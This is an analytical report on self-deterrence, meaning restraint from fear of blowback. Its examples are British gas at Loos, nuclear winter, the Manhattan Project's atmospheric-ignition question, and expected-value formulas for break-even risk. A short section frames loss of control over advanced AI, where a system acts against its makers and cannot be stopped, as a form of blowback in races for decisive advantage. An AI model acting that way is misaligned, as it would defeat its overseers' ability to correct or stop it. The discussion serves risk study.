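# Self-deterrence: does the risk of ruining oneself restrain first strikes and bids for decisive advantage?

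## What self-deterrence means

Self-deterrence occurs when an actor holds back because it expects its own action to harm it, apart from any enemy retaliation. The term is used in the study of war, especially nuclear war, in which an attacker might ruin its own country even if the enemy never fired back. The same problem arises with advanced artificial intelligence, where a government or company may race for a commanding lead while suspecting that it could lose control of what it builds.

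The harm in self-deterrence is blowback, which returns to the actor through nature or its own technology rather than through an enemy's decision. Poison gas is the most literal example. The British Army first used gas on 25 September 1915, when it attacked the German lines near the French mining town of Loos. General Douglas Haig, whose First Army made the attack, had too few heavy guns for so wide a front and hoped that chlorine would make up the difference. According to the web history *The Battle of Loos, 1915*, his plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of gas, which the wind had to carry across no man's land.

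According to The Long, Long Trail's *The Battle of Loos*, the prospects for a westerly wind were improving at nine in the evening, and Haig confirmed the attack. By three in the morning the wind was slowing and shifting to the south, though it might pick up after sunrise. He set the gas release for 5.50, with the infantry to follow forty minutes later. At 5.15 the wind had strengthened only slightly, but he told his units to carry on. On the left of the attack, an officer of the Royal Engineers thought the conditions so poor that he refused to take responsibility for releasing the gas. His brigade ordered him to go ahead, and the cylinders opened ten minutes late. The gas incapacitated 130 men of one attacking battalion before they could advance.

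Elsewhere the gas worked. On the right it moved well, and with the help of smoke the leading troops took the first German positions before the defenders knew what was happening. The gas that went astray caused 2,632 British casualties, including seven deaths. That equals about 3.5 percent of the 75,000 infantry in the initial attack. The British suffered more than 50,000 casualties in the whole battle, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos*.

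Even this figure probably mixes different kinds of harm. Some men could not breathe in their gas helmets, took them off and walked into their own side's cloud. In one sector, German shells burst cylinders that were still in the British trenches. British soldiers breathed that gas because the enemy chose to fire, so it falls outside the definition of blowback, although the British had put the cylinders there.

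The engineer officer balked because he expected the gas to hurt his own side, which is self-deterrence on a small scale. His superiors saw much the same wind and went ahead, so expecting blowback is not enough by itself to restrain an attack.

A state that destroyed every weapon its enemy owned in a nuclear attack could still be ruined, even with no retaliation. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool much of the planet, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* reported the next year, he concluded that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger" for ruin to reach the aggressor. Scientists have disputed the severity of the cooling ever since. Climate models also cannot remove one difference from Loos. The British could count their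 gas casualties and do better next time, but Sagan remarked that nobody can check the long-term effects of nuclear war by experiment more than once.

### Fear of the enemy's reply

Most writing on nuclear strategy concerns a different fear, that of enemy retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survived. In the RAND Corporation's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter took credit for inventing the distinction and complained that the way others used it would satisfy neither laymen nor professionals.

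American policy in the 1960s relied on the threat of a second strike. In *Recommended FY67-71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum to the president on strategic forces, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for a "clear and convincing" ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker, even one that struck first. He called this "Assured Destruction". The Pentagon gave the example of killing 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. According to the US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara considered American forces far more than adequate for this, even after a surprise Soviet attack. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have this ability, so neither can strike first without expecting to be destroyed in return.

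Under mutual assured destruction, the attacker holds back for fear of the enemy's surviving weapons. One way to distinguish this fear from self-deterrence is to ask whether the leader would still hesitate if the enemy had no forces. Hesitation that would disappear was deterrence by retaliation, while any that would remain has another cause, possibly blowback.

Admiral Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter, gave a reason to doubt that any leader will ever have to decide on a first strike with only self-inflicted harm to fear. In *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998) pointed out that nothing in war goes perfectly, so even an all-out attack on missiles in fixed silos will miss some, and submarines and mobile launchers are harder still to find. He expected a surprise attack to end as a pyrrhic victory at best. If he is right, a leader considering an attack on another nuclear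 power will nearly always fear both retaliation and blowback, and historians will struggle to tell which fear restrained a leader who held back. The cases are clearer when the enemy has no nuclear weapons. Turner recalled that General Colin Powell had a plan drawn up in 1991 for using tactical nuclear weapons against the Iraqi army, and found it so unnerving that he had it destroyed. Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but this does not show that Powell feared for his own troops or country, because he may have had other motives.

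### Conscience, taboo and reputation

Moral restraint is the plainest of them. A leader may refuse to kill millions of people even if the attack would cost his own country nothing. Turner (2001), in *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, doubted that any president would fire thousands of warheads at Russia to disarm it, because the consequences were "too uncertain and too inhumane". "Inhumane" is a moral objection, but "uncertain" could refer to retaliation, blowback or both. Leaders seldom state their reasons for restraint more precisely.

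The nuclear taboo is a shared norm that treats any use of nuclear weapons as off-limits. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald popularized the term. Researchers at the think tank Defense Priorities say that breaking the taboo would have consequences beyond the destruction the weapons cause. Someone who has absorbed the taboo may reject using nuclear weapons without weighing the costs.

Fear for one's reputation, by contrast, is about how other people will react. In the early months of the Korean War, American and South Korean troops had retreated to a perimeter around the port of Pusan, and the public began to discuss nuclear weapons. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the economist recounts that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use them. An American president who held back to keep Britain's goodwill would be avoiding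 a real loss, but one that depends on what the British think and do. The loss would shrink if he could persuade them or keep his part secret, whereas persuasion would not reduce the harm from smoke in the upper atmosphere.

All these motives produce the same visible result, the absence of an attack, so they are hard to tell apart. The defense scholar Jeffrey Michaels gives an example in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (2024). Germany did not use gas against Poland in 1939, or against Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, although none of them was likely to retaliate with gas and Britain had not yet promised to do so on an ally's behalf. Michaels offers three explanations. Gas may have brought no military advantage. Hitler and his generals may have had bad memories of it from the First World War. Or they may have feared alienating international opinion, starting a chemical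 arms race and inviting others to use gas later. He finds the last explanation at least as plausible as the other two and calls it self-deterrence. But it combines concern for reputation with fear of later retaliation, and the absence of gas attacks cannot show how much each mattered.

### How writers use the word

Authors have used "self-deterrence" to mean quite different things. By Michaels's account, the word came into use in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it meant little more than self-restraint, usually the unwillingness of the United States or NATO to use nuclear weapons. Robert Jervis then gave it a psychological meaning, writing that states can frighten themselves with "figments of their imagination", as Britain did in the 1930s when its leaders greatly overestimated what the German air force could do to them. Richard Ned Lebow extended the idea to the domestic political, moral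 and psychological costs that leaders expect from a policy. Lawrence Freedman, writing in 2004, saw it as a tool, since a state can play on fears its opponent already has, including fears of things the state cannot bring about.

T. V. Paul narrowed the term further, in a definition Michaels quotes, to "self-imposed reputational concerns arising from moral, legal, and other normative considerations". Paul was writing about the long record of nuclear powers not using their weapons, especially against countries that have none, and reputation is a natural explanation for that. Michaels objects that the definition leaves out too much. In an interview, he described self-deterrence as actor B deterring itself rather than being deterred by actor A. His own definition covers a potential attacker's restraint out of fear of any consequences other than those the adversary threatens. It includes restraint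 caused by fear of angry allies, unrest at home or a costly occupation, or by a mistaken idea of what the enemy might do.

Turner used the word in nearly the opposite way. His "point of self-deterrence" is the level of nuclear damage in retaliation that would deter a nation from starting a nuclear war. The "self" refers to the would-be attacker's own judgment of that level, but all the damage comes from the enemy. In his 2001 lecture, Turner imagined a president announcing that he had wiped out the Russian nuclear threat and lost only New York City, and concluded that a single detonation on American soil was enough to deter the United States. He allowed that Russia and China might accept more, though not hundreds of warheads. He thought it illogical to set the point at one detonation for Americans and at hundreds or thousands for Russians.

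This threshold differs from what Turner called the "point of non-recovery", the amount of destruction after which a society could never be the same again. He used that point to work out how many weapons a country needs. To illustrate how few might be enough, he cited a 1987 MIT study, which estimated that 239 detonations on the American liquid fuel system would disrupt food supplies so badly that 60 percent of the population would die within two years. A leader may be deterred by damage well short of non-recovery, as the New York example shows.

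Defense planners often use "self-deterrence" as a criticism. They worry that a government will talk itself out of an action its opponent could not have prevented. The term has this negative sense in the title of NSI's *Avoiding Self-Deterrence in the Context of Nuclear Ambiguity*, a volume of essays on nuclear coercion by Russia, China and North Korea.

In this report, self-deterrence means restraint by expected blowback, where the action itself does the harm, through nature or the actor's own technology. This sense is narrower than Michaels's and excludes both Paul's and Turner's. It also excludes one of Michaels's central cases. In October 1962 President Kennedy feared that the Soviets would seize West Berlin if he attacked Cuba. Michaels counts this as self-deterrence because Moscow's public warning the month before had not mentioned Berlin. Here it counts as fear of retaliation, based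 partly on guesswork, because the Soviets would have chosen to seize Berlin. The definition does cover a Cold War worry that Michaels also mentions, that NATO might refuse to use nuclear weapons against a Warsaw Pact invasion because they would explode in West Germany, a NATO member.

This narrow definition excludes most of the historical episodes Michaels collects, leaving few cases to study. Its advantage is that blowback depends on physics and engineering as well as psychology. People can investigate whether smoke would reach the stratosphere or whether a technology would escape control, and they can try to change the outcome, in ways that aren't possible with an ally's anger.

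### Decisive advantage and AI

A perfect first strike would give the attacker a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that might come from technology without any attack.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Some strategists expect that the first state or company to build it would gain a decisive advantage, because the builder could use it for weapons, intelligence gathering and further research faster than anyone could respond.

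Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. For the makers this is blowback, as the drifting chlorine was for the British. It counts as blowback here even if the system pursues aims of its own and could be called an enemy, because the makers' own action created the danger and no rival had to do anything. If a rival government bombed the makers' data centers to stop them, the harm would come from an enemy's decision, and fear of it would be ordinary deterrence.

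### Five questions

Whether possible blowback restrains anyone depends on the answers to five questions.

Self-deterrence depends on whether the harm to oneself is likely and large enough. At Loos the harm was likely but small by the standards of the battle. A leader has to weigh the chance and size of self-ruin against what the action would win and what holding back would lose. At some break-even probability of self-ruin, the action stops being worth it.

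The effect of self-deterrence depends on whether both sides believe in it. A government convinced that its attack would freeze its own fields may hold back, but a rival that thinks the science is wrong remains free to attack. The rival may also press harder in a dispute if it knows that the other government is afraid.

Self-deterrence weakens as soon as people trust a precaution to protect them from the effects of their own actions, whether or not it works. At Loos, the British infantry carried gas helmets, and in one division's sector some of the gas cylinders stayed shut because the local wind was wrong. The men who tore off their helmets learned the limits of that protection only during the attack. Nuclear planners can likewise look for weapons and targets that make less smoke, and AI developers can look for ways to keep a system under control.

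The fear of harming one's own side may restrain a commander less in a crisis than during planning. When Haig gave the final order to release gas at Loos in 1915, his assault brigades had been waiting in the front line since half past two in the morning, and the attack was part of a joint offensive with the French. Both were reasons to go ahead despite a doubtful wind report.

Whether fear of ruining oneself leads to restraint depends partly on whether holding back would prevent the harm. The British could have prevented the harm from their own gas by not releasing it. But a leader who expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway cannot count on restraint to prevent it, and may see no reason to stop despite fearing it as much as anyone.

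## How likely self-ruin must be before an attack stops paying

Suppose that a government could attack and win everything it wanted, with no rival able to hit back, but that the attack might also ruin its own country. Let W stand for the value of victory, D for the cost of ruin and p for the chance of ruin. Holding back leaves things as they are and counts as 0. The expected value of attacking is then (1−p)W − pD: the value of victory times its chance, minus the cost of ruin times its chance. The attack pays only while this figure is above 0, which means while p is below

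p* = W/(W + D).

The break-even probability p* depends only on the ratio of D to W. If ruin is as bad as victory is good, p* is 50 percent. If ruin is nine times as bad, p* falls to 10 percent, and at 99 times, to 1 percent. The same fraction appears in some games between two rivals.

W and D are the decision-maker's own valuations, so two leaders who accept the same climate science can reach opposite decisions. A dictator who expects to be safe in a bunker and cares little about his country's harvests has a small D, so he will tolerate a large p.

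The formula also assumes that ruin cancels the victory, but at Loos Haig could gas some of his own men and still take the German trenches. When the harm comes in addition to the victory, an attack is worthwhile as long as W is greater than pD. If D is smaller than W, it is worthwhile even when the harm is certain. Haig's losses from the gas were small compared with those of the whole battle, so a commander who thought the battle worth fighting had little reason to call it off because of them.

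### When holding back is dangerous too

Holding back is rarely as safe as a value of 0 implies. Suppose it carries a chance q of a ruin just as bad, from a danger that victory would remove. Holding back is then worth −qD, and the break-even probability rises to

p* = (W + qD)/(W + D).

| Cost of ruin compared with value of victory | p* if holding back is safe | p* if holding back carries a 5% chance of ruin | p* if holding back carries a 20% chance of ruin |
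|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 9 times | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99 times | 1% | about 6% | about 21% |

The bottom row changes most. A government that regards ruin as 99 times as bad as victory is good would refuse a 2 percent risk if it felt safe, yet accept a 20 percent risk if it thought waiting carried the same danger. As D grows, p* approaches q and the government ends up choosing whichever option has the lower chance of ruin, so dread of ruin can push a government that fears waiting toward attack.

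This reasoning holds only if victory would remove or reduce the danger. If the danger would persist unchanged, it threatens the gains from victory as much as it threatens the status quo, and the break-even probability returns to exactly W/(W + D). For example, the risk of a terrible pandemic gives a country no reason to risk a nuclear winter, because winning a war would not stop the pandemic.

### When nobody knows the probability

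The formula comes from expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results and picks the act with the highest total. In this theory, doubt about p matters only through the average. Suppose ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, so that p* is 10 percent. A leader who thinks p is four times as likely to be 1 percent as 30 percent has an average of 6.8 percent and should attack. If he finds the two estimates equally credible, his average is 15.5 percent and he should hold back. In both cases he would decide the same way if every scientist agreed on the average figure.

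Doubt can raise the average estimate a great deal, though, when the official estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

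One in a thousand is a modest guess at the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The other figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to defend, because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It had run for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. After correcting the argument, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

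Many people avoid bets whose odds they don't know, a habit economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if there are more, so no estimate of their number, including an average, supports both.

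Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave ambiguity aversion a mathematical form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In their model, a person holds a set of plausible probabilities, values each act at its worst expected result across that set, and picks the act with the highest value. The leader who thought p might be 1 percent or 30 percent would use only 30 percent. Attacking is then worth 0.7W − 0.3 × 9W, or −2W, so he holds back even if he thinks 30 percent is much less likely than 1 percent.

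However, he holds back only because doing so is worth a known 0. Suppose he also thinks that doing nothing carries some chance of the same ruin, anywhere from nothing to 40 percent, and that victory would end this danger. The worst case for holding back is now −3.6W, so under the same cautious rule he attacks. He would do so whenever the worst plausible danger of waiting exceeded about 22 percent. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors restraint when the status quo is familiar and the weapon is unfamiliar, but it gives a leader no such reason for restraint if he knows as little about his enemy's plans as about the climate.

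The rule also depends on who draws up the set of plausible probabilities. One alarmed scientist can determine the decision if the leader takes his estimate seriously, and so can one alarmed intelligence officer on the other side of the argument. Expected utility gives each estimate only as much weight as the leader thinks it deserves.

### Waiting to find out

Doubt about p is a better reason for restraint when the leader can learn more before acting. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied firms deciding whether to make investments they cannot reverse. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so it should require more than a barely positive expected profit.

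The same holds for an attack. Suppose the loss from ruin is still nine times the value of victory, W. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that the feared effect is physically impossible and a 10 percent chance that it is real, in which case the attack would cause ruin half the time. The average p is 5 percent, below the break-even 10 percent, so attacking now has a positive expected value of 0.5W. But if a year of research would settle the question, the leader could wait and attack only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.9W. He should wait unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 0.4W.

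This advantage can disappear in two ways. Research may not settle the question, as Sagan complained about nuclear war, whose long-term effects nobody can check by repeated experiment. Or the enemy may hide his missiles or build more of them, ending the opportunity to attack, and then holding back is as irreversible as attacking. A general in a crisis may face both problems at once. Someone developing a weapon in peacetime, or even in a long war, usually has more freedom, because building a device commits him to much less than setting it off.

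### Whether ruin can be infinitely bad

Some people think no gain could offset the destruction of their country or of humanity. In the formula, D is then unlimited and p* falls to zero, so any chance of ruin, however small, rules out the act. The usual objection is that every act carries some chance of ruin, so this rule would forbid everything.

Ord and colleagues answer this with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so disaster seems just as likely if one holds on to it, and the two risks balance. The formula for a dangerous status quo gives the same answer, because when D is enormous the government only has to compare the chance of ruin if it attacks with the chance if it doesn't.

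That keeps the rule from forbidding every option, but the rule still gives absurd results. An unlimited D would forbid a cure for cancer if it raised the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Few people live by such a rule, and governments don't regulate by it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists the thresholds that American regulators apply to the risk of killing an individual. For toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency accepts a lifetime risk of between one in a million and one in 10,000 for the most exposed person.

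A finite D can still be very large, and p* correspondingly small. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent pointed out that one reassuring bound on the risk from colliders, two in a hundred million, allowed an expected 120 deaths when multiplied by the world's population. He calculated that to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a thousand trillion a year, even if future generations were given no value. The objection rules out an infinite D, but it doesn't rule out a limit as strict as Kent's.

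### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, gave a few people reason to ask these questions about a real weapon. In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of colleagues at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They considered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen.

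Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe recalled the question in a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, fuse and release energy, heating the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse. If the reaction sustained itself, it would burn through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Bethe placed it in 1942, right after Teller raised the problem.

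While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe worked out how easily nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Konopinski later studied the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

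The fullest account of the physics is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first atomic test. It examines whether each newly heated region of air would gain more energy from fusion than it lost. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy as they move through hot air. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes. Where a quantity was unknown, the report uses a value that exaggerates the danger. One version of the calculation treats every collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

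The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at the highest temperatures they considered, the energy losses were less than three times the gains. But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to such temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their estimate that this would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, they expected collisions between radiation and electrons to drain away more energy and stop the reaction.

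They were confident, but they ended the report by asking for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory did some of that work, calculating that igniting even an ocean with twenty times its actual share of heavy hydrogen would take a 20-million-megaton bomb. The largest bomb ever exploded, in a Soviet test in 1961, yielded roughly 50 megatons.

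### Three in a million

The story that the builders of the bomb accepted a specific risk of destroying the world comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. According to the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above about three in a million. The answer came out slightly lower, so the work went on. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and doesn't match the quoted text.

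When a professor of radiation physics repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations. An article in Nautilus also questions Buck's interview, because many of Compton's quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

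LA-602 gives another reason to doubt the number. It compares energy losses with energy gains, which yields a safety margin, and never estimates the probability of ignition. To get a probability from that margin, someone has to judge how likely it is that the physics contains an error large enough to exceed it, and no record shows that anyone in the project made that judgment. Compton may have remembered a real conversation about how much risk would be tolerable, but the claim that a calculation came out just under his limit is hard to believe.

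Taken at face value, the limit implies a very large D. If three in a million was his break-even probability, Compton thought the end of the world was about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good, even though he believed the bomb might keep the Nazis from winning the war. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Read literally, that remark rules out any risk, which contradicts a limit of three in a million.

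Bethe's certainty deserves some scrutiny too. He had been less absolute soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". As Ord and colleagues point out, a proof that something is impossible establishes this only if the proof is sound. A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining doubt, and Bethe had one. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later republished, Bethe (2020) compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star, where fusion is more frequent and yet the carbon in the sun would take several million years to burn up. A momentary flash leaves almost no time for such reactions.

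Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously and assigning first-rate people to it. He objects that wartime secrecy kept outside physicists from checking the result, that the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb, and that they were deciding on behalf of everyone else in the world.

Ord supports his doubts with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got three times that. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were counting on. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the 1942 calculations should have been below 1 percent, and Castle Bravo makes him doubt that it was. The comparison is a fair warning about confident physicists,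 but the Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the size of an explosion and had no reason to exaggerate, whereas LA-602 calculates an upper limit and makes assumptions that favor ignition. A threefold mistake would still have exceeded the narrowest margin in LA-602, but only at temperatures that no bomb of the time could produce in enough air.

Ord suggests two precautions that would have been possible even in secret. A second team could have studied the problem independently, and another group could have been assigned to make the best case against going ahead, including that even a very small remaining risk was too large. Kent goes further for modern physics experiments and wants people to agree on an acceptable risk well before the experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in it.

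There is little sign that such a debate took place in the 1940s. In 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb underwater, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe seemed exceedingly weak to an outsider. That amounts to a threshold of zero, but he was more afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that the argument for safety was flimsy.

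The worry also reached the German government. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. But self-deterrence may not explain why Germany never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. According to Nautilus, the German scientists held back because they doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

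Neither country, then, gave up a bomb for fear of igniting the atmosphere. The Americans had about three years between Teller's question and the first test, on 16 July 1945, and could keep building while they checked the physics, so the checking hardly slowed them. By the time of the test most of them regarded the danger as a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it. But James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought for an instant as he watched the explosion that the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Irish Times.

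## Nuclear winter as a cost to the attacker

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would chill the country that dropped the bombs along with everyone else. Nobody has been able to rule this out by calculation, as physicists did with their 1942 worry about igniting the atmosphere. Scientists who study nuclear winter mostly agree on what a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would do to the climate, but their estimates of how much soot the same war would put there differ by a factor of about twenty-five.

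### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires kilometers away. The blast that follows can feed these fires by breaking gas lines or smother them under rubble. How much burns depends on the fuel load, the weight of flammable material per square meter of ground. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review of four decades of research, explain that several teams estimated fuel loads from population density. Fuel per person varies from place to place and is hard to measure.

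Intense fires on flat ground in light wind may merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from every side toward a central column of rising hot air. A firestorm burns almost everything inside it and carries smoke very high. Otherwise the fires may form a conflagration, which advances along a front and carries less of its smoke to such heights. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but many of its buildings were wooden, and researchers disagree on how readily a modern city would burn that way.

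Only a few percent of what burns turns into smoke. Soot, or black carbon, is the part of the smoke that matters most for the climate because it absorbs sunlight so well. Very intense fires tend to make less smoke overall, but a larger share of it is soot.

The soot then has to rise. The fire's heat carries it up, but rain washes some of it straight back down. Sunlight warms the dark particles that remain and can lift them farther, a process that scientists still understand poorly. Soot in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens, usually comes down within days or weeks. If it reaches the stratosphere above, where there is almost no rain, it can spread around the world and stay up for years.

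Smoke in the stratosphere warms the air there and leaves the ground colder, darker and drier. Crops can fail after quite small changes. Sagan noted that the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet the freezes in 1816 were so hard that people remembered it as the year without a summer. He added that one degree of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

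The weight of soot in the stratosphere is roughly the area burned, times the fuel burned on each square meter, times the share of that fuel that becomes soot, times the share of that soot that reaches the stratosphere. Scientists are least sure of the last three figures. If each could be half or double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from one-eighth to eight times its best estimate.

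### Sagan's argument against a first strike

Sagan and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, calculated the climate effects of nuclear war. Other scientists call the group TTAPS, after their initials. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war lowered land temperatures to about −20°C within a month and kept them below average for 300 days. In his 1983 article, Sagan asked what this meant for a government considering a first strike.

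His argument starts from the idea that the effects on climate would be minor up to some number of explosions and then quickly become severe. He put this threshold, "very roughly," at 500 to 2,000 warheads. A few hundred explosions over cities might be enough because of the smoke. If no cities burned, it would take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level, which would throw up dust and start some fires.

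A disarming first strike would need more warheads than that. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each had at least several dozen bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. Sagan estimated that a strike would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, allowing two or three for each target.

Those warheads would also have to raise enough smoke or dust, and the argument is most vulnerable on this point. Many missile silos, especially American ones, stood among farmland and brush. Sagan answered that other targets, particularly in Europe and Asia, were close enough to forests and cities to start great fires. Under his standard assumption about dust, his argument needed those fires. He put the threshold for fine dust at about 100 million metric tons and assumed that each megaton raised 25,000 tons. At 500 kilotons each, the yield he gave as typical,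 2,200 to 4,500 warheads would raise only about 28 to 56 million tons. Under his "severe" assumption, which was six times higher, dust alone would have been enough.

The harm then has to come back to the attacker. Sagan expected the wind to bring it within about ten days, and a 3,000-megaton war to probably wipe out the American grain harvest. Leaders also have to know about the danger beforehand. Sagan compared nuclear winter to a Doomsday Machine, Herman Kahn's name for a device that would destroy everyone automatically, which cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Since American and Soviet scientists had both worked on the problem, he concluded that a major first strike was now "much less rational, and therefore, perhaps, much less probable."

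If every step holds, a disarming attack on a superpower is close to certain ruin, and no plausible value of victory would justify it. Sagan thought an attacker could not stay safely below the threshold against the United States or the Soviet Union, because each had too many targets. He allowed that an attack on all the fixed forces of Britain, France or China might not cause a nuclear winter, and in those cases he relied on the victims' ability to retaliate, especially from British and French submarines, to deter an attack. His argument implies that fear of nuclear winter protected the superpowers better than it protected smaller nuclear states.

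### The objections of the 1980s

Sagan himself acknowledged that the TTAPS model was one-dimensional, so it simulated the vertical movement of smoke but not its spread across the globe. He expected a three-dimensional model to reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, so that a drop of 40°C would become about 30°C. Critics also said that the model left out climate feedbacks and handled the removal of smoke by rain poorly.

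Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model. Their paper *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) described a much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. They thought human extinction very unlikely and saw no sharp threshold, but they still expected a large war to damage harvests badly, including in countries far from the fighting.

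Losing the threshold weakens Sagan's argument more than the milder temperatures do. If there is a threshold, an attacker who needs thousands of warheads is sure to cross it. Without one, the harm grows gradually with the size of the attack, and a leader might accept a few degrees of cooling to be rid of an enemy. That leader's position would be closer to Haig's at Loos, where the harm accompanied the victory without cancelling it.

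Other critics questioned the smoke estimates. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, 1986) showed that the published figures were far enough apart to support either minor or massive effects on the climate. In his main case, for example, Sagan assumed that 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs would burn, with 15 kilograms of material per square meter and 3.6 percent of it rising as smoke, which makes 124 million tons. The inner cities add only 13 million, because he assumed that they covered a much smaller area and gave off less smoke for each ton burned. The total of 137 million tons is above his threshold of about 100 million, but it would fall below if suburbs gave off half as much smoke as he supposed.

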